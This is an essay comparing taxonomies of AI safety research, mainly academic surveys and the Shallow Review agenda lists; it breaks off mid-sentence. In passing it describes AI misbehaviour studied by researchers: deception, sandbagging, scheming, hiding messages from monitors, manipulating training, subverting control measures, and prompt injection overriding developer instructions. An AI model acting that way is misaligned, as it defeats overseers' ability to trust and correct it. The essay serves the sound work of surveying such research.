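| Survey | Date | Unit of classification | Dividing principle | Top-level categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues | July 2023 | Methods | Stage of development | Data; training; evaluation |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2023 | Properties | What a trustworthy model is like | Reliability; safety; fairness; resistance to misuse; explainability and reasoning; social norms; robustness |
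| Yao and colleagues | August 2023 | Targets | What to align with | Instructions; preferences; values |
| Shen and colleagues (Tianjin) | September 2023 | Mostly methods | Source of the failure, in part | Outer alignment; inner alignment; interpretability; attacks; evaluation |
| Ji and colleagues | October 2023 | Research directions and methods | Changing a system, or checking and governing it | Forward alignment; backward alignment |
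| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | Unsolved problems | Kind of work needed | Scientific understanding; development and deployment methods; sociotechnical challenges |
| Shen, Knearem and colleagues | June 2024 | Research questions | Which side adapts | AI to humans; humans to AI |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | April 2025 | Risks and safeguards | Stage of a model's life | Data; pretraining; post-training; editing and unlearning; deployment; commercial use |
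| *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* | May 2025 | Reward mechanisms | Phase of reward-based training | Feedback; reward design; optimisation |
| Pan and colleagues | August 2025 | Methods | Timing relative to decoding | Before; during; after |
| Song | April 2026 | Methods | Stage of building alignment data | Response synthesis; preference evaluation; preference instantiation |
| *Complex Feedback* | August 2026 | Types of feedback | Form of the feedback | Comparisons and rankings; scores; language |

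## How do agenda lists from the safety community divide the field?

Agenda lists classify current lines of work, whereas most of the surveys above classify methods, problems or properties of AI systems. For each line of work, the lists usually record who is doing it, who funds it and why its backers expect it to reduce risk. The most detailed are the *Shallow review* editions of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which are mainly reference works for people who want to know what became of an idea or who else is working on it.

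### Two earlier overviews

Neel Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* in 2021 to explain what alignment researchers were doing. The research ranged from decision theory to training language models to summarise text, so Nanda began with the researchers' reasons for doing it.

Nanda also described the field by institution. The larger groups included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which mostly tried to clear up confused concepts, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He guessed that the center's most typical project concerned assistance games, in which an AI system helps a person while working out what that person wants. Most other areas were fairly small, and he suspected that the field lacked researchers, especially senior ones, more than it lacked money.

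A classification by institution goes out of date quickly. By the time *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) appeared, MIRI had turned to policy, and the review listed MIRI's agent foundations work as inactive.

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author reworked the 2021 list *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for readers worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The original was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk. The new version kept many of the same areas and added a few, but gave quite different reasons for working on them. It rated each area for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and pointed out some that few people worked on, such as making AI systems averse to gaining power.

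### Who compiles the Shallow reviews

Arb Research, a consultancy, produced *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* with funding from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy. The compilers call their reviews shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and don't spend long on any of them. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours on each in 2025, or roughly 140 hours in total for the 70 or so agendas in the 2025 edition.

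The agenda lists cover technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. They leave out policy and deliberate misuse, among other things.

The 2025 edition came out on 17 December 2025 and seems to be the latest as of early December 2026. Its compilers told a reader that they were considering replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated one.

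### A complete entry: sparse coding

Sparse coding is a branch of interpretability. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Sparse coding therefore rewrites the whole list as a sum of patterns, or features, from a large dictionary:

a ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

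Here a is the list of activations, each d is a feature, and each weight w is how strongly that feature is present. The method keeps nearly all the weights at zero, so only a few features account for any one list. Researchers hope each feature will match a single concept that people recognise, such as medicine or, ideally, lying. They usually find the dictionary of features by training a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder.

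The 2025 edition has an unusually full entry on the subject.

| Field | Entry for sparse coding |
|---|---|
| Summary | Break activations down into features that match interpretable concepts |
| Theory of change | Get a principled breakdown of the activations, then use it to identify deception and other misbehaviour |
| General approach | Engineering and cognitive |
| Target case | Average |
| Orthodox problems | Specifying values; misgeneralised goals; superintelligence that fools its supervisors |
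| See also | Concept-based interpretability; reverse engineering |
| Names | Nine, including Leo Gao and Jack Lindsey |
| Critiques | Five |
| Funders | Roughly everyone, including the leading AI companies |
| Estimated staff | The equivalent of 50–100 people working full-time |
| Outputs | 44 papers and posts |

The theory of change is very brief and doesn't explain how anyone would know that the dictionary had a feature for every kind of deception, or what they would do after finding such a feature. The critiques are more informative, because several challenge the first step. One reports that sparse autoencoders can "interpret" a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Another reports that two autoencoders may learn different features from the same data, so the breakdown into features may be less principled than it looks. In a third, a team at Google DeepMind reports negative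 results on practical tasks and gives the research a lower priority.

Other entries give less detail. The entry on debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, has no staff estimate and lists only one critique, from 2022.

The information in each entry has also changed. In 2023 the compilers included five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, such as operational security and commitment to the common good. They put a question mark against all five in every entry to remind readers how little people in the field know about one another. The compilers dropped the criteria in 2024 because they had made their point and the criteria were now clutter. That year they also listed publicly announced funding, such as $55,000 for one theoretical agenda and more than $10 million for work on provable safety, but stopped collecting those figures in 2025.

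### From understanding and control to black-box and white-box

The 2023 edition had four main categories. "Understand existing models" covered behavioural tests, interpretability and the study of how models learn. "Control the thing" covered ways to change what a model does, including training on human feedback. "Make AI solve it" covered using AI systems to supervise or align other AI systems. "Theory" covered subjects such as agency, corrigibility and cooperation. A fifth part listed laboratories and smaller research groups that pursued many approaches at once, which the compilers found awkward to fit into a list of topics.

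In 2024 the compilers kept the four categories, added "Safety by design" for work that avoids deep learning, and replaced the fifth part with a miscellaneous category. "Safety by design" had only one entry.

The 2025 edition divides research into seven categories: black-box safety, white-box safety, safety by construction, make AI solve it, theory, multi-agent first, and evals (evaluations). Black-box researchers work mainly with a model's training, inputs and outputs, while white-box researchers look inside the model. Evals became a separate category because there were so many of them. The edition also has a section on AI companies.

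Several lines of work moved between categories as a result.

| Line of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Control | Control | Black-box |
| Activation engineering | Understand; control | Control | White-box |
| Capability evaluations | Understand | Understand | Evals |
| Debate | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it; black-box |
| Systems with provable safety | Theory | Control | Safety by construction |
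| Cooperation among AI systems | Theory | Theory | Multi-agent first |

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety explains its new main split only briefly. According to its methodology page, the compilers changed the structure to accommodate shifts in the field and to make agendas depend less on charisma and more on the type of solution. The second change is easy to see in the entry titles. The 2024 edition had entries for "Timaeus: Developmental interpretability", after a research organisation, and "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez", after two people. In 2025 the Timaeus entry became "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", and Bowman/Perez no longer had its own entry.

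*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* suggests a further reason in a footnote, which defines interpretability as working out what a trained model is computing but adds that much of this work is aimed at changing models. If so, separating understanding from control will often divide a single project. In activation engineering, for example, researchers alter a model's activations as it runs, which both tests a theory of how the model works and changes its behaviour. Activation engineering had two entries in 2023, one under each category, but only one in 2025, under white-box safety.

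The new boundary between black-box and white-box safety has exceptions too, and the compilers concede that the white-box category isn't conceptually clean. They put steering a model while it runs under black-box safety, although the entry describes it as manipulating internal representations or the probabilities of words. Lie detectors are under white-box safety, although some use only a model's answers. Unlearning includes both kinds of work, so the compilers sorted its papers into "mostly black-box" and "mostly white-box" within a single entry.

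The split also applies to only two of the seven categories. The other five are defined by the subject, the kind of work or who does it, so a paper that uses interpretability to study several interacting models could fit at least two categories. The term "control" has also narrowed, from a main category in 2023 and 2024 to a single agenda within black-box safety in 2025.

The compilers put provable safety in a different category in every edition, though its central idea changed little. That idea is an AI system whose outputs come with a proof or other guarantee that they are safe. Any change in the size of "Theory" between 2023 and 2025 therefore partly reflects changes in how the compilers classified research.

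### The thirteen "orthodox" problems

The compilers also classify agendas in two ways that cut across the categories. First, they guess which of 13 problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, posted *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* in August 2023, partly to keep a permanent copy of a tweet he often referred back to. Under each problem, he explained how his Safeguarded AI programme would solve it if the programme proved feasible. For example, human values are hard to specify, so he would specify only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water.

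Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives the number of 2025 agendas for each problem. A "pivotal process" in the table is a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise in new conditions | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
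| Agents with very different goals will seek the same things, such as resources | 8 |
| An AI system might escape from confinement | 8 |
| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair and sane | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence over values | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
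| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes probably require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

Many agendas are assigned to more than one problem, so the table contains 128 assignments, 79 of them to the top three problems. The problems at the bottom are not necessarily neglected. In 2024 the compilers explained that four problems were largely outside the scope of their review: the last one in the table, dangerous capabilities, fairness, and the risk that someone else deploys first. Much of the work on that risk is presumably in policy, which they exclude.

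The counts also aren't weighted by the size of each agenda. The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents with an estimated three people working on it, counts towards three problems. "Iterative alignment", the compilers' name for improving a model by repeatedly adjusting its outputs, counts towards none, though it includes RLHF and they estimate that more than 500 people work on it. In the 2024 entry, they wrote that this agenda implicitly casts doubt on the framing.

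That comment points to a disagreement about the list. The list describes the difficulties to expect if powerful AI systems are likely to deceive people, resist correction and escape. Many people who train models for a living expect fewer difficulties and would probably choose different problems. The website describes the list as "noncanonical" and as reflecting one view of the field. "Orthodox" is a label for that view and doesn't mean that most researchers hold it.

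### Ngo's grid

The second cross-classification comes from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Ngo argued that people are confused about the difference between alignment and capabilities research. He sees alignment and capabilities as primarily properties of AI systems, which makes the terms less useful for describing research.

Ngo looked for features that make research valuable, such as attention to a system's worst behaviour and a scientific approach. *Defining alignment research* distinguishes engineering, which aims mainly to make things work, from science, which aims mainly to understand how they work. Ngo's grid has three rows, for engineering, the science of behaviour and the science of a model's internal workings, and three columns, for the average case, the pessimistic case and the worst case.

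*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* renamed the average case "optimistic" and added a fourth row, for mathematics and philosophy. These examples come from its entries.

| Approach | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering: improve outputs by trial and error | Training on human feedback | Keeping a model's written reasoning honest | Security research on language models |
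| Behavioural: study how outputs depend on inputs | Preparing to align an automated alignment researcher | Red teaming | None |
| Cognitive: study the algorithms inside | Shard theory | Sparse coding | Natural abstractions |
| Mathematics and philosophy: supply concepts | None | Formalising the boundary between an agent and its environment | Formal models of power-seeking |

Shard theory treats an agent as a collection of competing influences, and research on natural abstractions tests whether different minds develop similar concepts. The empty cell in the bottom row makes sense, since people who expect current methods to work have little reason to develop new foundations. The empty behavioural cell is less clear-cut, because the compilers classed control as both engineering and behavioural, and as targeting the worst case.

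The compilers seem to have changed the meaning of the columns as well as a name. Ngo uses "worst-case" to describe the behaviour a researcher studies, while the compilers use it to describe how hard alignment will be. In their optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and models find it hard to deceive people without practice. In their worst case, power-seeking is widespread and models hide messages or manipulate their own training. The pessimistic case is everything in between.

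These two meanings can lead to different classifications. Red teamers look for a model's worst behaviour, so their work should fall in Ngo's worst-case column. The compilers labelled red teaming "pessimistic" in 2024 and "average" in 2025, perhaps because it deals with the models that exist now. The label for sparse coding changed in the same way. The 2025 edition also mixes the two sets of names, since its method section defines an optimistic case but its entries refer to an average one.

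All these labels are guesses by non-specialists, and specialists sometimes disagree with them. A researcher in agent foundations complained that the 2024 edition labelled his work worst-case instead of pessimistic and listed a problem that the work wasn't meant to solve. The compilers corrected both. Another researcher said that reducing work on collective intelligence to two of Dalrymple's problems lost some nuance. The labels are good enough for finding agendas that share an outlook, but counts of agendas in each cell would be unreliable.

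### How the lists grew

The first edition had about 200 links. The compilers included any agenda they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. They said this probably left them a couple of months behind.

For the 2024 edition, the compilers collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the 100 that did best on votes and novelty. They also searched conferences and arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, for work by people who don't use the forums. The finished list had about 300 links. They described their test for inclusion as "vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them.

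The search for the 2025 edition was much more systematic. The compilers gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. They included "steerability" because some academics use it as a rival term. They added all the papers by about 120 safety researchers, all the year's Alignment Forum posts, several existing lists of papers and a year of Twitter posts. This gave them more than 3,000 candidates.

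A language model then discarded irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the others. It missed things systematically, so the compilers went through the remaining links again by hand. They had drafted the categories themselves, and an attempt to have AI revise them to fit the papers went badly. Ten friends reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the compilers then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

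The final version has about 800 links, although the method section also gives a figure of about 700. Either is more than double the 300 links for 2024. The compilers attribute the increase both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search. They estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have added only 60 links, so the search probably explains most of the increase.

Even the wider search favours certain kinds of work. A relevant paper is easy to miss if its authors use none of the three search terms and belong to none of the usual circles. The compilers also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that researchers can already write a paper about. Earlier-stage work may have no public document to link to. They warn that the absence of a paper or researcher from the list isn't strong evidence of irrelevance.

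### Overlap, miscellany and invented titles

The miscellaneous category was a particular weakness of the 2024 edition. It held work that was hard to classify and organisations that pursued several agendas at once, including Google DeepMind's safety team, the Center for AI Safety and the British and American government institutes. The compilers thought much of the most interesting work was there, and concluded that either their categories were wrong or a tree was the wrong structure.

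A tree puts every item in one branch, which suits an organisation with a single agenda but not a laboratory with ten. The 2025 edition partly solves this problem by listing the companies separately. It has no general miscellaneous category, but its entries for "other interpretability", "other evals" and "other corrigibility" contain 48 outputs in total.

The compilers kept the tree in 2025 but let work appear on more than one branch. One paper, on how debate might support an argument that a system is safe, appears under debate, black-box uses of AI to align AI, and asymptotic guarantees (the study of what a safety method would achieve with unlimited resources). Such overlap distorts counts of both papers and staff. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 staff, so adding up the staff of every entry would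 probably count those people twice.

The most serious known error was in "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach", an entry on AE Studio, a technology company that looks for promising but overlooked ideas. Soon after the 2025 edition appeared, a commenter who seems to have belonged to the company pointed out that all three listed outputs had invented titles, although the links led to real papers with other names. The only critique listed, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't seem to exist, and its web address contained "example-critique". The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

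The compilers said they had written the review themselves, used language models for only one simple task at a time, and watched the results closely. They have since corrected the titles in the entry and removed the critique.

Other mistakes remain in the corrected version. The entries on synthetic data and inoculation prompting both list a paper on inoculation prompting, a method of preventing bad behaviour by asking for a mild form of it during training, but they name different authors for it. The list also gives conflicting authors for a paper on unsupervised elicitation. Readers who use the list to find research will therefore get more reliable titles and authors from the linked papers.

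## Where do surveys and agenda lists put the same research?

Surveys and agenda lists sort different kinds of things, so the easiest way to compare them is to look up the same research in each. The table places eight lines of work in the four pillars of Ji and colleagues, the three categories of Anwar and colleagues, and the seven categories of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Placements marked "inferred" follow from a scheme's headings and definitions but may not be stated in the source.

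| Research | Ji and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | *Shallow review, 2025* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Learning from feedback | Methods: finetuning (inferred) | Black-box safety: iterative alignment |
| Sparse autoencoders | Assurance: interpretability (inferred) | Methods: interpretability (inferred) | White-box safety: sparse coding |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Distribution shift: adversarial training; assurance: red teaming (both inferred) | Methods: jailbreaks and prompt injections | Black-box safety: safeguards; evals: red teaming |
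| Debate | Learning from feedback: scalable oversight | Methods: evaluation, under scalable oversight (inferred) | Make AI solve it; also black-box safety and theory |
| Tests for deception | Assurance: safety evaluations (inferred) | Scientific understanding: agents | Evals: several entries |
| Multi-agent safety | Distribution shift; assurance | Scientific understanding: multi-agent safety | Multi-agent first |
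| Agent foundations | Outside the four pillars | Left out | Theory |
| Job losses from AI | Governance, if anywhere (inferred) | Sociotechnical challenges: socioeconomic effects | No entry |

All three schemes put sparse autoencoders under interpretability, which is their closest agreement. They nearly agree about learning from human feedback, but a newcomer could miss it in the 2025 list, where the heading is "iterative alignment". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* introduced that name to replace "prosaic alignment", on the grounds that a label should be acceptable to the people it covers. The 2025 list has a separate entry, "data quality for alignment", for research on collecting better human preferences.

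### Debate and tests for deception

A debate between two models ends with a human judge's decision. Debate is a training method when developers use that decision to reward the winning model, and a form of evaluation when they use it to check whether a model answered a hard question correctly.

Ji and colleagues emphasise the role of scalable oversight in training, while Anwar and colleagues treat it as one of seven difficulties with evaluation, alongside mistakes by human raters and biases in models that act as judges. Scalable oversight matters for evaluation because a test score means little if the marker can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

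The 2025 list instead classifies debate by who does the work. It puts debate in "make AI solve it", next to research on using weak models to supervise strong ones. The entry's premise is that, in the limit, true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. If so, people could get reliable work from AI debaters without having to trust them.

These placements don't reflect a disagreement about whether debate works. An experiment in which judges kept siding with the wrong debater would count against using debate for training, evaluation or delegation, but someone who looked only under evaluation could easily miss it.

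Tests for deception can also be listed outside evaluation. Anwar and colleagues have a challenge called evaluation, but they put the question of how to measure an agent's tendency to deceive people in a separate category on agents.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the subject much more finely. The list has separate entries for tests of deception, sandbagging and scheming. A pharmacy chatbot would be deceiving a customer if it said a cheap medicine was out of stock in order to sell a more expensive one. It would be sandbagging if it deliberately failed a test of its knowledge of poisons, and scheming if it behaved well under supervision as part of a long-term plan to pursue some other goal. Two more entries cover tests of whether models can detect that they are being tested and whether they can hide messages in their text. The staff estimates range from 1–10 people for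 hidden messages to 30–80 for deception.

Some of this extra detail is there because research on deception grew quickly after the 2024 survey. The entries also include critics' objections that, in much of this work, the test scenarios are contrived and researchers attribute human traits to models that are only playing along with the scenario.

### Jailbreaks and multi-agent safety

Surveys and agenda lists may treat a jailbreak as an unfamiliar input, a security breach or something for a filter to catch. Ji and colleagues put training on hostile prompts under distribution shift and finding those prompts under assurance. Anwar and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a security threat. They point out, among other weaknesses, that models have no robust way to give some parts of their input more authority than others, so text on a web page may override a developer's instructions.

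The 2025 list has a "safeguards" entry for classifiers, monitors and other defences that operate while a model is in use. The entry's theory of change is that developers can build strong layers of protection on top of an unsafe model. A filter of this kind has no obvious place in the four pillars, because it checks individual answers in order to block them, not to train the model or find out how well aligned it is.

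All three schemes cover multi-agent safety, but they include different things under it. Ji and colleagues are concerned with systems that each behave reasonably alone but cause harm together. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a stock market plunge that interactions between automated traders helped cause. Anwar and colleagues add the risk that many agents built on the same model will all fail at once.

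Only two of the six entries in the 2025 list's "multi-agent first" category are mainly about interactions between AI systems. The others include "aligned to who?", on how to respect the variety of human values, and "aligning to the social contract", on deriving an AI system's values from principles of civic life. Anwar and colleagues would probably put both under their challenge on values, in the sociotechnical category. The compilers seem to count people and institutions as agents, so the category's size is a poor guide to the amount of research on groups of AI systems.

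### Agent foundations and job losses

Agent foundations has a main entry only in the 2025 list. Ji and colleagues describe it briefly in their overview of theory, mentioning work on corrigibility, on how a system could learn values, and on how to reason about logical facts one has not yet worked out. Anwar and colleagues leave it out.

The list gives theory a lot of space for the number of people working on it. Eight of its nine theoretical entries have staff estimates (agent foundations has none). These add up to between 14 and 73 people, even if some people are counted twice, compared with more than 500 for iterative alignment. Listing by agenda therefore makes small lines of work easy to find, but it can mislead readers about how researchers spend their time.

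Economists have written a great deal about job losses, but only the 2024 survey has a main entry for them. Ji and colleagues mention automation in their introduction, as one of the opportunities that advanced AI could bring. Policies to help displaced workers might fit under governance, but Ji and colleagues' governance pillar is about making AI systems safe and aligned.

The 2025 list excludes "indirect risk", which probably explains why it has no entry for job losses. It includes some related work for other reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy and other institutions, appears under "aligned to who?". GDPval, a test of how well models do economically valuable work, appears under "AGI metrics", which covers tests of progress towards artificial general intelligence. An economist might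 use GDPval to study which jobs are at risk, but its stated purpose in the list is to help predict how soon more capable AI will arrive.

### What each document records

| | Ji and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | *Shallow review, 2025* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of classification | Research directions and methods | Unsolved problems | Research agendas |
| Reasons for the work | One argument for the whole field | A motivation for each challenge | A theory of change for most agendas |
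| People and funders | Not recorded by topic | Not recorded by topic | Recorded in most entries |
| Critiques | Part of the discussion | Part of the discussion | A separate field in many entries |
| Main readers | Beginners | Researchers new to the subject | People looking up work or choosing a topic |
| Revision | Six versions from 2023 to 2025 | Journal version in 2024 | New edition each year |

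Ji and colleagues justify alignment research in three steps: AI systems bring growing risks, misalignment is an important source of those risks, and alignment research addresses it. Someone could accept all three steps and still doubt that a particular method would help. A theory of change is easier to challenge because it is narrower. In the 2025 entry on unlearning, for example, the theory is that developers could make a model safer by erasing dangerous knowledge after training, which would be cheaper than training a new model. The critique listed in the same entry is a paper whose thesis is that existing evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive, so readers can see which step is in doubt. However, the compilers give no theory of change in the entries on inoculation prompting and on steering a model while it runs.

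The list also includes information about companies, which a survey of methods would have little reason to collect. The compilers estimate that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies they compare, and report that OpenAI has no public alignment agenda. This information helps readers who are looking for a job or deciding what to fund, but it is little help in judging the quality of the research.

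The documents differ most in scope on governance. Ji and colleagues make it one of their four pillars, and Anwar and colleagues pose more questions about it than about any other challenge, while the list excludes policy. The list does cover ethics, with entries on the values models already have, written constitutions for models, and whose values models should follow.

All three teams place misuse at or beyond the edge of their stated scope, but all of them cover it, so a taxonomy's stated scope is only a rough guide to its contents. The list, for example, has entries on testing whether models could help make biological or chemical weapons, and on preventing people from removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download. Leaving these topics out of a guide to AI safety would be hard to justify, and the same techniques often help against both accidents and misuse.

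Ji and colleagues kept much the same main categories throughout, but the 2025 list's taxonomy is specific to that year and will need to change again, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety. Frequent revision makes it easier to add new subjects to the list, such as training a model to have a particular character, but harder to trace an old subject from one edition to the next.

### The best case for each

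Surveys are much better at explaining how things work. On training that takes place after pretraining, the 2025 entry offers a one-line description, a few names and 16 papers. Ji and colleagues go through the procedure step by step, with the mathematics. For instance, they explain how a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

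P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If one answer about cough syrup has a reward of 3 and another has a reward of 2, a pharmacist should prefer the first about 73% of the time. If the gap is 3 instead of 1, the figure rises to about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the pharmacists' actual choices as likely as possible. One limit of this method is that a single score for each answer can't represent two groups of pharmacists who want opposite things.

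Surveys also define terms that agenda lists may leave unexplained. The 2025 list's entry on AI systems with guaranteed safety recommends the approach for "not requiring that we solve ELK", without saying that ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Ji and colleagues name the problem in full and cite the work that proposed it. Anwar and colleagues wrote most of their sociotechnical chapter for readers with only a general familiarity with language models.

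The paper by Anwar and colleagues also has the advantage of peer review, which took place on OpenReview, a public website for reviewing papers. Specialists checked parts of the 2025 list more quickly and informally, and one entry still contained invented titles. The lists also don't claim to select the best work. The 2024 compilers explicitly declined to comment on quality and linked to one researcher's opinion instead.

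The best argument for the lists is that they record facts that rarely appear in papers. Teams seldom publish a paper to announce that they have abandoned a project, so a survey can go on describing a method long after its inventors have stopped working on it. The 2025 list has a "graveyard" of inactive work and a separate section for groups that are active but have published nothing on their agenda that year. This information may be more useful than a careful definition to a student choosing a supervisor or a funder looking for neglected work.

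The lists are also quick to use. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* describes itself as unreadably long and designed for searching. It recommends that most people read only the editorial and skim the section on their own field. A searchable list suits someone who already knows the name of an idea, but a beginner would usually do better to start with a survey.

### Two communities or one?

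Academic surveys and the safety community's lists involve some of the same people, so these differences don't seem to reflect a clean split between two groups. The survey by Anwar and colleagues has 42 authors, and at least 11 of them are among the researchers named in the 2025 list. Stephen Casper appears in five entries, including those on unlearning and filtering training data, and the compilers thank him for his help. Tomasz Korbak appears in the entry on monitoring models' written reasoning, and David Krueger, the survey's senior author, appears under activation engineering and assistance games. The compilers also found papers through a collection of links by Daniel Paleka, another of the survey's authors.

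Zhaowei Zhang of Peking University helped write both surveys. Lauro Langosco, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, led the CoinRun study that Ji and colleagues use to explain goal misgeneralisation.

Ji and colleagues cite forum posts for criticisms of outer and inner alignment, and Anwar and colleagues take their definition of alignment from a post by Paul Christiano. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, in turn, lists the Peking University survey and the 2025 survey of full-stack safety among related reviews. Its compilers sometimes classify reviews as research outputs. For example, they list the paper on open problems in mechanistic interpretability under "other interpretability".

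Much of the contrast therefore comes from the kind of document. The same person may want a survey to teach a new student and a list to find a collaborator. But the communities also differ. No author of the Peking University survey seems to be named in the 2025 list, although the list's compilers acknowledge that academic safety research in China is growing. The economist Anton Korinek and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who helped write the 2024 survey, work on subjects that mostly fall outside the list's scope. The overlap is strongest among technical researchers in Britain and North America, and an English-language forum is probably an unreliable place to look for everyone else.

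### A taxonomy from Berkeley

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* is hard to classify as either a survey or an agenda list. A postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) posted it on a forum and invited corrections, as the compilers of an agenda list might. But it classifies research areas, as many surveys do, and includes no names, funders or theories of change.

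It groups 31 research areas under eight main headings: alignment, security, robustness and reliability, interpretability and transparency, formal methods and structured reasoning, evaluation and deployment, model governance, and socio-technical factors. It is the only one of the four schemes with a plausible place for all eight lines of work in the comparison. Debate, multi-agent safety and learning from human feedback come under alignment, jailbreaks under security, and agent foundations under formal methods. Sparse autoencoders would fit under interpretability and tests for deception under evaluation, though both placements are inferred. Job losses would fit under societal impact, which includes effects on the economy.

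This wide coverage comes partly from keeping each area very brief. Societal impact gets two sentences, and the author explains that such topics are relevant to safety but less associated with it. He also warns that the amount of detail reflects how well he knows a topic, not how important it is. Some headings are misleading. Someone looking for research on regulation would find almost nothing under "Model governance", which covers managing data, preventing faults during finetuning and watermarking outputs.

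The CHAI researcher keeps theoretical and empirical work together, which avoids a common division. The 2025 list has a separate category for theory, so a proof about when a reward can be hacked could be listed far from an experiment on the same subject. His scheme puts both under "optimization pressure and failure modes". He concedes that his categories still overlap. For example, goal misgeneralisation belongs under that heading, but misgeneralisation also appears under distribution shift.

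In the replies, one reader wanted to combine the two genres and turned the taxonomy into a spreadsheet, with added columns for each topic's theory of change, foundational papers and surveys, academic labs working on it, and ways to get involved. Theories of change would be graded "Plausible", "Hope" or "Grand Hope". Another commenter pointed to an earlier taxonomy, which the CHAI researcher said focused on work at AI companies, while his own leaned towards academia.

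The spreadsheet would be very useful if people filled it in, because it would connect the explanations in surveys to the practical information in lists. Filling it in would take a lot of work, though. A theory of change for "uncertainty quantification" is hard to write because people study how confident a model should be for many different reasons. Writing one for an agenda is easier because the people working on it often share an aim.

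### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025) combines the genres differently. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore that brought together AI scientists from many countries, and it builds on the International AI Safety Report. Like an agenda, it identifies priorities for future work, but it aims to represent a broad range of researchers rather than the goals of one group.

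"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" divides research into three types. Development covers creating trustworthy AI systems, assessment covers evaluating their risks, and control covers monitoring and intervening after deployment. The division follows a model called defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that a single failure is less likely to cause harm. If training leaves a chatbot willing to recommend a double dose of a medicine, a test might reveal the problem before release, and if the test misses it, a monitor might still block the answer.

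Under these definitions, learning from human feedback would count as development and tests for deception as assessment, though these placements are inferred. Sparse autoencoders are harder to place because researchers might use them to improve a model, look for hidden faults or monitor it in use. The scheme sorts research by the stage at which people act, so, like other pipelines, it has difficulty with tools that are useful at every stage.

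The Singapore scheme is closer to the Peking University scheme than to the 2025 list. Its development category resembles forward alignment, and its assessment category resembles assurance. The main difference is in control. Ji and colleagues treat monitoring after release chiefly as a way to inform the next round of training, while the Singapore scheme also explicitly covers stopping harm as it happens, which includes filtering out jailbreaks.

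Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj and Stephen Casper worked on both the consensus and the 2024 survey. The 2025 list includes Bengio for his Scientist AI proposal. It also lists Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the consensus, under guaranteed-safe AI. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety includes the consensus among its related reviews.

The Singapore scheme and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* have authors in common but use "control" differently. In the Singapore scheme, the term applies to any deployed system, including a well-behaved one. In the *Shallow review*, it is a much narrower agenda, in which researchers assume that an AI system is trying to subvert safety measures and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. A paper on detecting ordinary faults in a hospital chatbot after its release would be control research in the Singapore scheme but not in the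 *Shallow review*.

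## Do the categories match how research papers group?

The schemes above are based on judgement. Other researchers have grouped papers by comparing their wording, references or authors. Several survey headings, including interpretability and learning from feedback, roughly match the groups they found, but the broadest divisions, such as forward and backward alignment, do not.

### Five clusters in 2022

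Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected papers from arXiv and posts from the Alignment Forum, then used an algorithm to group similar texts. They named the five resulting clusters:

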